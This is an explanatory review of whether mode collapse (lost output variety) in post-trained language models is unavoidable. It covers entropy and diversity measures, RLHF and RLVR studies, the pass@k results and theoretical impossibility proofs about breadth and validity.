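# Is mode collapse in trained language models an inherent trade-off or a solvable problem?

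## What mode collapse is and what would make it unavoidable

Mode collapse is a loss of variety in which a language model puts most of its probability on a few of the many acceptable outputs. A user who asks a chat assistant for a random number or a short poem in several fresh conversations may get much the same answer each time. This happens mainly after developers have trained a raw text predictor to be an assistant. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, the essayist Gwern lists consequences such as prose that all sounds alike, models that drift into rhyme when asked for unrhymed verse, and a weaker ability to simulate a varied population for social research. He suggests that developers accept the problem because the same training makes the default answer visibly better, while the lost variety is noticeable only to someone who compares many answers.

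The dispute is whether this loss is unavoidable in any reliable model or a flaw in current training methods and data.

The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. A GAN trains two networks against each other, one to produce images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. The "modes" are the peaks of the real data, such as the ten digits in a collection of handwritten numerals, and a collapsed generator produces only a few of them. A GAN's output is compared with its training data, but an assistant's is compared with the set of acceptable answers, because nobody wants an assistant to reproduce the web's mistakes and gibberish as often as they occur there.

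Mode collapse is different from "model collapse", the decay that occurs when developers train a model on text from earlier models, then train another on that model's output, and so on. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) credits Shumailov and colleagues (2024) with showing that rare outputs progressively disappear in this process. Mode collapse, by contrast, can arise in a single round of training on human writing. The two can still reinforce each other. Gwern points out that researchers and companies use ChatGPT so widely to write and rate text that even models without preference training come to imitate its narrowness.

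### The stages of training

A base model has learned only to predict text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the prompt, and repeats the process. The training rewards probabilities that match the frequencies in real text, so when a prompt has several plausible continuations, a good base model spreads probability among them.

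Post-training covers everything after that. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example answers and train the model to reproduce them. SFT can narrow a model by itself. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) notes that if each prompt comes with a single example answer, the loss is lowest for a model that gives that answer with probability one.

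Preference training uses judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model that predicts those judgements, then adjust the language model to score highly on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but fits the language model to the judgements directly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, a verification function replaces the reward model in RLVR, and the rest of the training loop stays the same.

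Reinforcement learning can drag a model far from sensible text, so developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the one that SFT produced. The quantity they maximise is then

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and KL is a measure of difference explained below. Any objective of this sort has a target distribution, the distribution over outputs that would score best on it. For this one, the target is the reference model's distribution reweighted towards high reward. A model can therefore end up narrow because its target is narrow, or because training went astray on the way to a broad one.

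### Measuring variety

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. In bits, it is H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over the possible outputs x. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0, and one that chooses evenly among eight answers has an entropy of 3 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of answers, which is eight for 3 bits.

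Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another: KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]. It is zero when the two are identical. It is also asymmetric, which matters for collapse. If p is the trained model and q the reference, the divergence is infinite when p gives any probability to an output that has zero probability under q. Dropping outputs increases the divergence much less. If the trained model puts all its probability on one answer that had a probability of one half under the reference, the divergence is exactly 1 bit.

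Users can change a model's sampling temperature without retraining it. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature T above 1 flattens the distribution, and a T below 1 sharpens it. Raising the temperature can't undo mode collapse if the sensible alternatives have become as improbable as nonsense, because it makes both more likely. Suppose one token holds 99.9% of the probability and a thousand nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.1%. The nonsensical tokens' combined share rises to about 5% at T = 1.4 and 41% at T = 1.9.

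Entropy over whole answers is hard to compute because there are too many possible answers to list, so researchers compare a sample of answers instead. The crudest common measure is the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) divided by the total number of n-grams, which reflects only wording. Embedding distance comes closer to measuring meaning. A separate network turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar texts placed near each other, and the score is one minus the average similarity between pairs. These measures can move in opposite directions. When Karouzos and colleagues followed the open model family Olmo 3 through its training stages, its stories became more varied in their n-grams and much less varied in their embeddings.

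Average distance has a flaw of its own, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, describe: it loses sensitivity as variety grows. If a large sample divides evenly into two groups of identical answers, wholly unlike each other, the average distance is 0.5. Four such groups give 0.75 and eight give 0.875, so a doubling of the variety barely shows at the top of the scale. Their alternative borrows from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species. To compute the Vendi score of n answers:

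1. Build an n × n table of similarities, with 1 for an identical pair and 0 for a wholly dissimilar one.
2. Divide the table by n and find its eigenvalues λ, which are never negative and add up to one.
3. Take exp(−Σ λ ln λ), the exponential of their entropy.

The Vendi score is 1 for sixteen identical answers and 16 for sixteen wholly dissimilar ones. Sixteen answers in two equal groups of duplicates have two eigenvalues of one half and score 2, and doubling the number of groups doubles the score. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a survey and benchmark of such measures, finds that most measures in the Vendi score's family can be read the same way. The score depends on the similarity function the user picks, and it counts wrong answers the same as right ones. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise pairing it with a measure of quality.

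### The 2022 posts and the first controlled test

The term entered discussion of language models with *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an essay that the AI-safety company Conjecture published on 8 November 2022. Its author was janus, a pseudonymous researcher who then worked there. The essay mainly examined text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model from OpenAI. When asked "are bugs real?", the model repeatedly replied that there was no one answer to this question, with a probability above 99% on many of the tokens. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas OpenAI's older base model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42.

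janus gave two reasons for thinking that this was more than ordinary overconfidence. Raising the temperature did not help. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text broke down into word salad while still circling the stock reply. The stock replies also behaved as attractors: when janus rewrote a sentence in the middle of an answer, the model accommodated the change for a while and then often returned to the same ending, sometimes word for word. But the narrowness was not total. A prompt that imitated a Python interpreter drew a fairly flat spread of random numbers from the same model.

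The essay's title originally attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Eleven days later, in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus reported that text-davinci-002 had not been through RLHF. A commenter then pointed to OpenAI's newly published description of the method, which was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Jan Leike of OpenAI had told another commenter that a mix of previously trained models wrote those outputs. So this form of SFT was enough either to produce mode collapse or, if some of those models had been through RLHF, to copy it from them.

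In March 2023 Conjecture published a failed replication, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. It tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 was gone, and the base model's entropy was not consistently higher across four prompts. The first version of the comparison used the wrong base model, and Conjecture conceded that one of the results was weaker than hoped. Conjecture also noted that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, released after the post was written, did show RLHF making a model's probabilities less well calibrated.

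A commenter raised a more fundamental objection, that next-token entropy may be the wrong measure. The original essay had relayed an account from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, of a model that his team had over-trained to produce positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, its stories ended in a wedding party. Such a model could have many plausible next words at every step and still reach the same ending each time. The replication is therefore evidence that 97 is not a signature of RLHF, but it leaves the variety of whole answers largely untested. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* later measured next-token and whole-answer diversity separately, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently.

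These observations all came from commercial models whose training the observers could only guess at. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran the first controlled comparison of SFT and RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 posts with summaries for SFT and about 64,000 human comparisons for the reward model. They then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model wrote better summaries, both of Reddit posts and of news articles it had not trained on, but its summaries of a given post were much less varied, as measured by distinct n-grams and embedding distance.

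Later papers that cite this result tend to omit its limits. A third measure, which counts how often one output contradicts or implies another, showed no meaningful difference. Early tests on instruction following also showed no meaningful difference, though the team suspected that its measures suited short outputs better than long ones. The diversity comparison also included no base model, so it cannot show how much diversity SFT had already removed.

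Kirk and colleagues also tried to preserve variety by strengthening the KL penalty towards the more varied SFT model. Within the range they tested, a stronger penalty lowered quality, as expected, but it also reduced the variety of summaries for a given post. This trend must reverse at some point, because a strong enough penalty would leave the SFT model unchanged.

Some tasks depend on the variety that mode collapse removes. West and Potts (2025) found in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models* that base models did better than aligned models at generating random numbers, playing games in which a predictable player loses, and writing poetry.

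### Ten answers, six of them valid

To see what quality does and does not require, suppose a prompt has ten possible answers, six of which are valid and equally good. Validity is the total probability the model assigns to those six.

| Model | Validity | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of answers | KL from the uniform model (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all ten | 60% | 3.32 | 10 | 0 |
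| Even over the six valid answers | 100% | 2.58 | 6 | 0.74 |
| 95% on one valid answer, 1% on each of the other five | 100% | 0.40 | 1.3 | 2.92 |
| One valid answer only | 100% | 0 | 1 | 3.32 |
| One invalid answer only | 0% | 0 | 1 | 3.32 |

Moving from the uniform model to one that is always right and spreads its probability evenly over the valid answers lowers entropy by 0.74 bits. No method can avoid this loss, because the model must stop giving the four invalid answers. Losing the remaining 2.58 bits doesn't improve validity, because the even model and the fully collapsed one are both right every time. A model can also seem collapsed without losing all of those bits. If it puts 95% of its probability on one answer, a user who asks sixteen times has a 44% chance of seeing only that answer.

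The example also shows that the choice of diversity measure can create a trade-off. The quality-diversity frontier is the greatest diversity attainable at each level of quality. If diversity is the entropy of all outputs, the frontier falls from 3.32 bits at 60% validity to 3.00 at 90% and 2.58 at 100%. If diversity measures only how evenly a model covers the valid answers, the frontier is flat at six effective answers. When a study reports falling entropy along with rising accuracy, the fall may therefore reflect only the removal of errors.

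Real base models do not start with equal probabilities for all valid answers. Suppose instead that the base model gives 50% to one valid answer, 2% to each of the other five, and 10% to each of the four wrong ones. Its validity is again 60%. If post-training removes the wrong answers and keeps the proportions among the valid ones, the most likely answer rises to 83% and the entropy is 1.04 bits, or about two effective answers. The resulting model looks collapsed, but post-training only removed errors, and the unevenness was already in the base model.

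### Five senses of "inherent"

Whether collapse is inherent depends on what it is supposed to be inherent in. A loss of diversity is inherent in correctness itself if it follows logically from requiring correct outputs. In the toy case, only the loss of 0.74 bits does.

A loss can also result from limited training examples. Suppose the developers show the model three of the six valid answers and give it no information about the other seven candidates. If the model sticks to those three, it is always right and its entropy is 1.58 bits. If it guesses among the other seven, it is wrong four times in seven. A better training formula cannot supply the missing information, but more examples could, as could examples of wrong answers or a pattern that lets the model generalise from the three answers to all six. This kind of limit therefore depends on the information the model has, and may loosen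 when it gets more.

Suppose next that the developers know exactly which answers are valid, and a checker gives each valid answer a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. The even model, the model with 95% on one answer and the fully collapsed model all earn an expected reward of 1. The expected reward doesn't favour variety, which survives only if something else in the training preserves it. Collapse would then be inherent in the objective, and a different objective could remove it.

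Human data can also produce the same outcome. If judges have a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text over equally good unfamiliar text, the six answers no longer earn equal rewards, and a model that maximises the reward will favour the familiar one. A slight bias may be enough. Dierking and colleagues cite earlier work in which preference training turned a small majority among annotators into a strong preference in the model. Fixing this would require different judgements or a correction for the bias, since a formula that reproduced the judges' tastes perfectly would also reproduce their bias.

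Finally, mode collapse may persist because preserving variety is expensive. Kirk and colleagues also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes sixteen summaries and the reward model picks one. It beat RLHF on summary quality, and its outputs across different posts were at least about as varied as those of plain SFT on two of the three measures. But it requires sixteen drafts for every answer, so developers seldom use it in deployed systems. A company might accept collapse indefinitely to avoid that expense, even if collapse is avoidable in principle.

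Most positions in the debate rely on one of these senses. Some hold that a model must concentrate probability to behave competently. janus came close to this view in remarking that text-davinci-002 resembled a goal-directed agent more than a simulator of possible texts. Learning theorists have offered proofs that breadth and validity conflict when a model learns from examples alone. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective produces collapse by construction, whatever algorithm optimises it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. Other researchers blame the data, whether the typicality bias of human judges or, as Karouzos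 and colleagues argue, the mix of examples used in post-training. Kirk and colleagues suspected that both sides were partly right, in that developers must eventually trade variety against performance, but current methods have not yet reached the point where improving one requires giving up some of the other.

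## The view that reliable behaviour requires concentrated probability

A base model only has to match the many ways a text might continue, but an assistant has to write one good continuation, and a single badly chosen word can spoil the rest. If competence depends on avoiding such errors, mode collapse may be part of that competence, and training that restored variety would make the model less reliable.

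### Predicting and acting

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) develop this argument most fully in *Predicting vs. Acting*, which distinguishes world models, trained to predict text, from agent models, trained to act. A prompt almost never settles what the answer should look like, so a base model samples from all the documents that could follow it. It also relies more on recent words than on distant ones, because recent words usually predict human text better. One incoherent token can therefore make the rest of the text incoherent. An agent can write a long, coherent answer only if it can roughly predict what it will write later, which requires that it have few real choices left to make.

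The paper supports this with the theory of planning in reinforcement learning. An agent that can choose its next state does at least as well as one that moves among the same states partly by chance, and planning is useless when chance decides everything. A base model's output is very random at the start of training, so training steers it towards stretches of text that have earned high reward before and after which it can predict its own output. The probability assigned to those stretches is no longer available for predicting what people write.

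Li and colleagues tested that last step on base and RLHF-trained versions of two open model families, Llama 2 and OLMo. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is lower for a better predictor. Across nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers, news and chat transcripts, the RLHF models predicted consistently worse than their base models. This held even for chat data of the kind that developers use in preference training. The gap remained after the team trained both versions further on each collection.

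When the RLHF models continued text they had generated themselves, the most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. On human text, the RLHF models were, if anything, slightly less certain than the base models. The concentration therefore appears mainly when the model is writing, as the argument predicts.

The team looked for signs of a plan by sampling 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and aligning them with a program that biologists use for genetic sequences. The RLHF models' answers to a prompt shared long verbatim passages, which the paper calls anchor spans, in the same order, with varying text between them. On average, the most common 10-gram for a prompt appeared in 60% of the answers. The base model's answers showed no common outline, even though the team had adjusted the sampling to give them similar overall n-gram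 diversity.

The evidence and the argument are both compatible with more variety than these models show. The planning result is an inequality that allows equality, so an agent that picks at random among equally good routes can do as well as one that always takes the first. A language model also conditions each token on the ones it has already sampled, so it can start at random and then continue consistently from there. It has to avoid branches that lead to bad results or that it can't complete, but the argument doesn't limit it to one good branch.

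The conflict with prediction also holds only under certain conditions. No model can match both web text and an ideal assistant's responses on the same prompt, but the prompt can indicate which of the two the user wants. Li and colleagues limit their claim to models of fixed capacity, and they suggest a system that uses a world model to predict and an agent model to act. They acknowledge that they tested few models and only one kind of alignment, and that they did not repeat runs with different random seeds.

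### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, put a number on the narrowing. They treat a model's possible answers as a tree that forks at each token, and define the branching factor as

BF = exp(H / N),

where H is the entropy of the whole answer, in natural-log units, and N is its length in tokens. This is the effective number of choices per token. A branching factor of 1 means that the model has no choice at any step.

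They drew 50 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1, sampling each token from the smallest set that held 90% of the probability. For short answers, they added up the exact entropy at each step. For long ones, they used the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, which converges to the same value as the answers get longer. The main comparison covered base and aligned versions of Llama 2 (13 and 70 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion). The tasks included exam questions, news, stories, text with banned words and prompts made of random characters.

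Alignment made the branching factor two to five times smaller overall and up to ten times smaller at the start of an answer, for example reducing it from 12 to 1.2. This effect was larger than that of model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt. But the branching factor also tended to fall as an answer went on, even in base models and even when the prompt was random characters. When researchers replaced a model's own text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model resumed writing. Part of the concentration therefore comes from a model conditioning on its own words, whether or not it has been aligned.

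Yang and colleagues tested the link to competence on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They compared cautious sampling (temperature 0.6, with the least likely tokens cut off) with unrestricted sampling at temperature 1. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, had learned to write long chains of reasoning from a stronger model's examples.

| Model | Accuracy, cautious sampling | Accuracy, unrestricted sampling | Relative loss |
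|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, aligned | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, aligned | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% |

With cautious sampling, the 70B base model was almost as accurate as its aligned version, so alignment at that size mostly added resistance to sampling noise. This is probably the paper's best evidence for the view that someone has to concentrate the probability, either the developer in training or the user through the sampling settings. The effect is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. The summary puts the loss for aligned models at typically under 10%, but the aligned 8B model lost twice that.

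However, each of these questions has one right answer, so any variation among the answers means some are wrong. Yang and colleagues say that a low branching factor may be desirable in such cases, and they are concerned only with tasks where people want variety. The table is therefore not evidence about whether a model must choose only one answer when several are right.

Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. They cut off DeepSeek-R1-Distill's answers at the 25th or the 200th token and had the model write new endings. Accuracy dropped sharply, and it dropped more when the cut came at the 200th token. They take this as a sign that the model was locked into one course. But when a model writes a new ending to its own answer, that ending should be right as often, on average, as the original. The drop must therefore depend on which openings they used, or on how they sampled and scored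 the new endings.

### Entropy and reward in reasoning models

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives the concentration view its most precise form. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They used no KL penalty and nothing else to preserve entropy. In every run, entropy fell steeply at first and then slid towards zero, while accuracy rose and levelled off. One curve fitted the relation between them:

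R = −a·exp(H) + b.

R is accuracy on held-out validation problems. H is the average entropy, in natural-log units, of the model's next-token distribution while it answers training problems. The positive coefficients a and b are fitted for each model and dataset. Accuracy rises by a for each unit fall in exp(H), and b sets the height of the curve. When H reaches zero, exp(H) is 1 and accuracy is b − a, which the paper treats as a ceiling.

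Apart from details of averaging, exp(H) is the branching factor. Under the formula, accuracy therefore falls linearly as the branching factor rises, and is highest when the model has no choices left. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.6, accuracy is 33% at H = 1, 49% at H = 0.1 and 50% at H = 0, so a model that has lost most of its entropy can gain little accuracy by losing the rest.

The runs followed this pattern. Averaged over the 11 models, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the entropy consumed in the whole run and 76% of the gain in accuracy. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%. Two coefficients were enough to fit curves with more than 200 points. An online summary that shares the paper's title, *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reports that coefficients estimated from the first 36 steps predicted the next 200 with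 an error of about 1%, and that the choice of training algorithm did not change the coefficients.

A close fit does not show that losing entropy improves accuracy. Both change during training, and the curve would look the same if repeated reward for correct answers caused both changes and neither caused the other. The fit also covers only runs in which entropy fell from its starting level towards zero. Cui and colleagues accordingly state the relation for training "without intervention", and they go on to test interventions.

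"The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models" traces most of the fall in entropy to a small share of tokens that are already probable and also lead to above-average reward, so training makes them more probable still. Ordinary entropy bonuses, which reward the model for spreading its probability, had not worked, so the paper proposes two other remedies. Clip-Cov leaves a few of these tokens, chosen at random, out of each update. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty only to the tokens that contribute most to the fall.

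verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of an open-source training library, reports that after the standard run's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was still more than ten times as high. KL-Cov's average score over seven mathematics benchmarks was 40.6 with a 7-billion-parameter model, against 38.6 for the standard run, and 52.2 against 45.8 with a 32-billion-parameter model. Clip-Cov scored 40.4 and 50.3. The runs with more entropy were more accurate, the opposite of what would happen if entropy and reward traded off at a fixed rate. Since the standard run had already reached its plateau, the ceiling at H = 0 seems to come from the standard training method, not the model.

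In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its level before training. Entropy dipped, recovered and then hovered around that level. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest kept rising and overtook that of a run without the bonus. They also measured the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy on seven benchmarks. The formula implies a strongly negative correlation on all seven, but they found one only in programming (−0.89). The five mathematics benchmarks ranged from −0.15 to 0.42, and instruction following came out at 0.63. These results come from one model trained on mathematics, but a single run is enough to show that accuracy can improve without a net loss of entropy.

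More entropy is not always better. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses low entropy as the only reward, with no answer key, and reports better reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites a similar result by Agarwal and colleagues and raises the question of whether entropy has any direct causal effect on performance. Making a model's most likely answer more probable can evidently improve performance if that answer is usually right.

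Too much entropy can also stop progress. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes runs of Qwen3-8B in which a common remedy prevented the collapse, but performance later stalled because excess randomness obscured the learning signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes a run without Clip-Cov in which entropy did not collapse but accuracy fluctuated, and another in which Clip-Cov slowed a collapse without stopping it. Reliable reasoning seems to depend more on where the entropy occurs than on how much there is in total.

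### The pass@k crossover

Average accuracy is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, while pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability q, pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)^k, so a small chance of success becomes a large one over many attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare base models with their RLVR versions. For mathematics, they tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with the same prompts and sampling settings for both versions of each model. The RLVR models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Programming and visual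 reasoning followed the same pattern, although the base models there had usually already had some post-training.

During a single training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. The base model could also solve nearly all of the AIME 2024 problems that the RLVR model could solve.

One objection is that a model given many attempts can guess the right number without sound reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model and the RLVR model each solved 25 of these. The base model produced at least one sound argument for 24, and the RLVR model for 23. The objection applies less to the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

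The arithmetic behind the crossover is less simple than a direct exchange of breadth for reliability. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems, A and B, in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but the base model does better from 14 attempts onwards, and at 128 attempts it scores over 99% while the trained model scores 50%.

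Each prompt has its own distribution, so the rules of probability did not require the gain on A to come with a loss on B. On B, training moved the last 5% from right answers to wrong ones, which made the model narrower and worse. A model that solved A 90% of the time and B 5% of the time would have been better at every k. The loss on B must come from how training on some problems changes the model's behaviour on others.

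Yue and colleagues also tested whether low entropy explains the crossover. They raised the RLVR model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so a lack of randomness accounts for only part of the loss. Adding a small KL penalty towards the starting model left pass@1 about the same but sharply reduced pass@128. Kirk and colleagues had similarly found that a stronger KL penalty reduced variety in summarisation.

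Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, had the opposite effect. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at both small and large k, which means it became more accurate and also solved a wider range of problems. This required information from a stronger teacher, which RLVR does not have, but it rules out the general claim that a more reliable reasoner must cover fewer problems.

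Researchers dispute how far the crossover extends beyond the original experiments. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still eventually scored higher. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger training runs could overtake it. Longer training alone did not help in their own experiment, where coverage shrank as training continued. In Cui and colleagues' runs, most of the 2,400 steps added little accuracy.

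*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite view in its title, claiming that RL can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model if the problems come in a suitable order. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) reports that controlling entropy improved both pass@1 and pass@k. It compares its results with those of other RL methods, so the improvement does not by itself show that the trained model can solve more problems than the base model.

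### Steady execution with varied plans

Much of the case so far rests on low entropy per token, but a model can have low entropy per token and still give varied answers. Suppose a model writes answers of 100 tokens. It chooses among 64 plans with equal probability at the first token, and the plan determines every later token. The answers have log₂ 64 = 6 bits of entropy, which is 0.06 bits per token and a branching factor of 1.04. By the usual measures this model has collapsed almost completely, yet a user who asks 16 times will see about 14 different plans.

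Suppose another model always follows the same plan but chooses evenly between two synonyms at six places. Its answers also have 6 bits of entropy and a branching factor of 1.04, so average token entropy can't be used to tell the two models apart. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this with a two-token example, in which choosing between two tokens twice gives the same branching factor as choosing among four tokens once and then having no choice. A higher branching factor doesn't guarantee that answers differ in substance either. At 1.2 choices per token, a 100-token answer has the equivalent of about 80 million equally likely versions, but all of them could end the same way, like the stories that always finished with a wedding party.

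The 64-plan model also meets Li and colleagues' requirement for acting, because it can predict its whole continuation once it has drawn the first token. Execution errors compound over the length of the answer, but they do so equally for a model with one plan if the 64-plan model carries out all its plans equally well. The strongest remaining argument for the concentration view is that it may not. Learning 64 plans takes more capacity and training than learning one, and reinforcement learning gives a model practice only in the plans it samples.

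Entropy in real models varies from token to token. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that it is higher at words that connect or redirect an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however". *R^3* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which a small set of high-entropy "forking tokens" disproportionately influenced the diversity of reasoning. A model could therefore become more deterministic at most tokens and still vary its choices at the few that determine the course of the answer.

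Present training methods do not reliably do this. Li and colleagues found anchor spans that form a fixed outline while the wording around them varies, as in the model with synonyms. The tenfold drop in branching factor comes at the start of the answer, where a model would often choose its plan, although an opening such as "Sure" commits it to very little. Jin and colleagues also found that the diversity of whole responses closely tracked token entropy as both fell during RLVR training. In current practice, then, low token entropy is a fairly good sign that variety has been lost, even though a model could have low token entropy and still give varied responses.

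## Proofs that breadth and validity conflict

The case for concentration so far rests on how trained models behave, and models trained in another way might behave differently. A proof would be stronger evidence because it could rule out combining validity and variety under any training method. Theorists have published several such proofs since 2023. Each depends on a definition of variety and an assumption about what information is available to the model, and some of the definitions differ greatly from what a user would call mode collapse.

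### A game with valid examples only

Most of this work uses a game called language generation in the limit, which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024. In the game, a "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all programs that compile. An adversary and a learner both know a list of candidate languages, which may be infinitely long. The adversary secretly picks one of them as the target, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string in K eventually appears. After each string, the learner outputs one that the adversary has not yet shown. The learner gets no feedback on its outputs, and it succeeds if all of them belong to K from some point on.

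The game puts no limit on the learner's computing power and assumes nothing about how often strings occur. An impossibility result in this setting therefore applies to every architecture, as Kleinberg and Wei (2026) point out in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*.

In an older version of the game, which E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin studied in the 1960s and 1970s, the learner has to name the target language. For many collections of candidates this is impossible. Suppose the strings are the whole numbers from 1 upwards. One candidate language contains all of them, and every other candidate leaves out exactly one. The adversary holds back 1 and reveals the other numbers in order until the learner guesses "everything except 1", which it must eventually do because that could be the target. The adversary then reveals 1, holds back the smallest number it has not yet shown, and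 reveals the numbers after it until the learner makes the corresponding guess. If this repeats forever, every number appears, so the target is the full set and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

A learner that only has to generate valid numbers can win the same game by outputting any unseen number except the smallest. If the target lacks 7, the adversary eventually shows 1 through 6. From then on, 7 is the smallest unseen number, so the learner avoids it.

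Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a winning strategy exists for every countable collection, meaning every collection that can be written as a numbered list. Their strategy keeps a chain of candidates, each contained in the one before, and outputs strings from smaller and smaller ones. Every string in a subset of K is valid, but the subsets can become very sparse. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) describes cases in which the strategy produces new valid strings forever, but from a vanishing share of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a learner could avoid this.

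### The impossibility theorem

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, answered the question for a strict definition of breadth. In their version, random samples from K replace the adversary's list, and the learner produces a generator, which is a probability distribution over strings. The generator is consistent if every string it can output is an unseen member of K. It has breadth if it can output every unseen member of K. They proved that if no learner can name the target in a collection, then no learner in a very broad class can achieve both properties. Such a learner's chance of failure does not shrink to zero, however many samples it gets.

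The class consists of learners whose generators meet this condition: a program can decide whether a given generator can ever output a given string. Any generator that writes one token at a time, with finite computation per token, meets it, including language models that call tools such as a code interpreter. Charikar and Pabbaraju, and Kalavasis's team, later removed this condition for collections that fail a variant of Angluin's criterion for naming the target.

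The proof shows that a generator with both consistency and breadth could be used to name the target language K, which is impossible for these collections. The generator's possible outputs, together with the training sample, would make up exactly K. A program could then compare the candidate languages with that set on a longer and longer list of strings and settle on the first that agrees. Kalavasis and colleagues extended the argument to random samples, which took further work. They showed that a learner can achieve consistency alone exponentially fast in the number of samples for any countable collection, but cannot achieve consistency with breadth at any speed if the collection doesn't allow the target to be named.

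The theorem applies to the whole-number game, where the unavoidable loss of breadth can be as small as one number, because the winning strategy described above omits exactly one number at any time. This still counts as mode collapse under the theorem's definition, since a valid string is missing. But a model that puts 95% of its probability on one valid answer and a little on each of the others has full breadth, because the definition depends only on which strings have a probability above zero. Ordinary language models give every string some probability unless the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens.

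Later accounts of the theorem can therefore mislead. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites it as proof that pushing hallucination below a critical threshold requires drastically reducing diversity. The theorem contains no threshold and does not quantify the reduction.

Kalavasis and colleagues tested whether looser definitions would remove the conflict. One allows a consistent generator to omit any finite number of valid strings. Another allows both omissions and invalid strings, as long as the outputs match K more closely than they match any other candidate. Both remain impossible for the same collections if the learner must also be stable, meaning that it eventually stops changing the set of strings it can output. Stability matters because the whole-number strategy meets the first definition without it. The strategy omits only one number, but that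 number keeps changing when the target is the full set.

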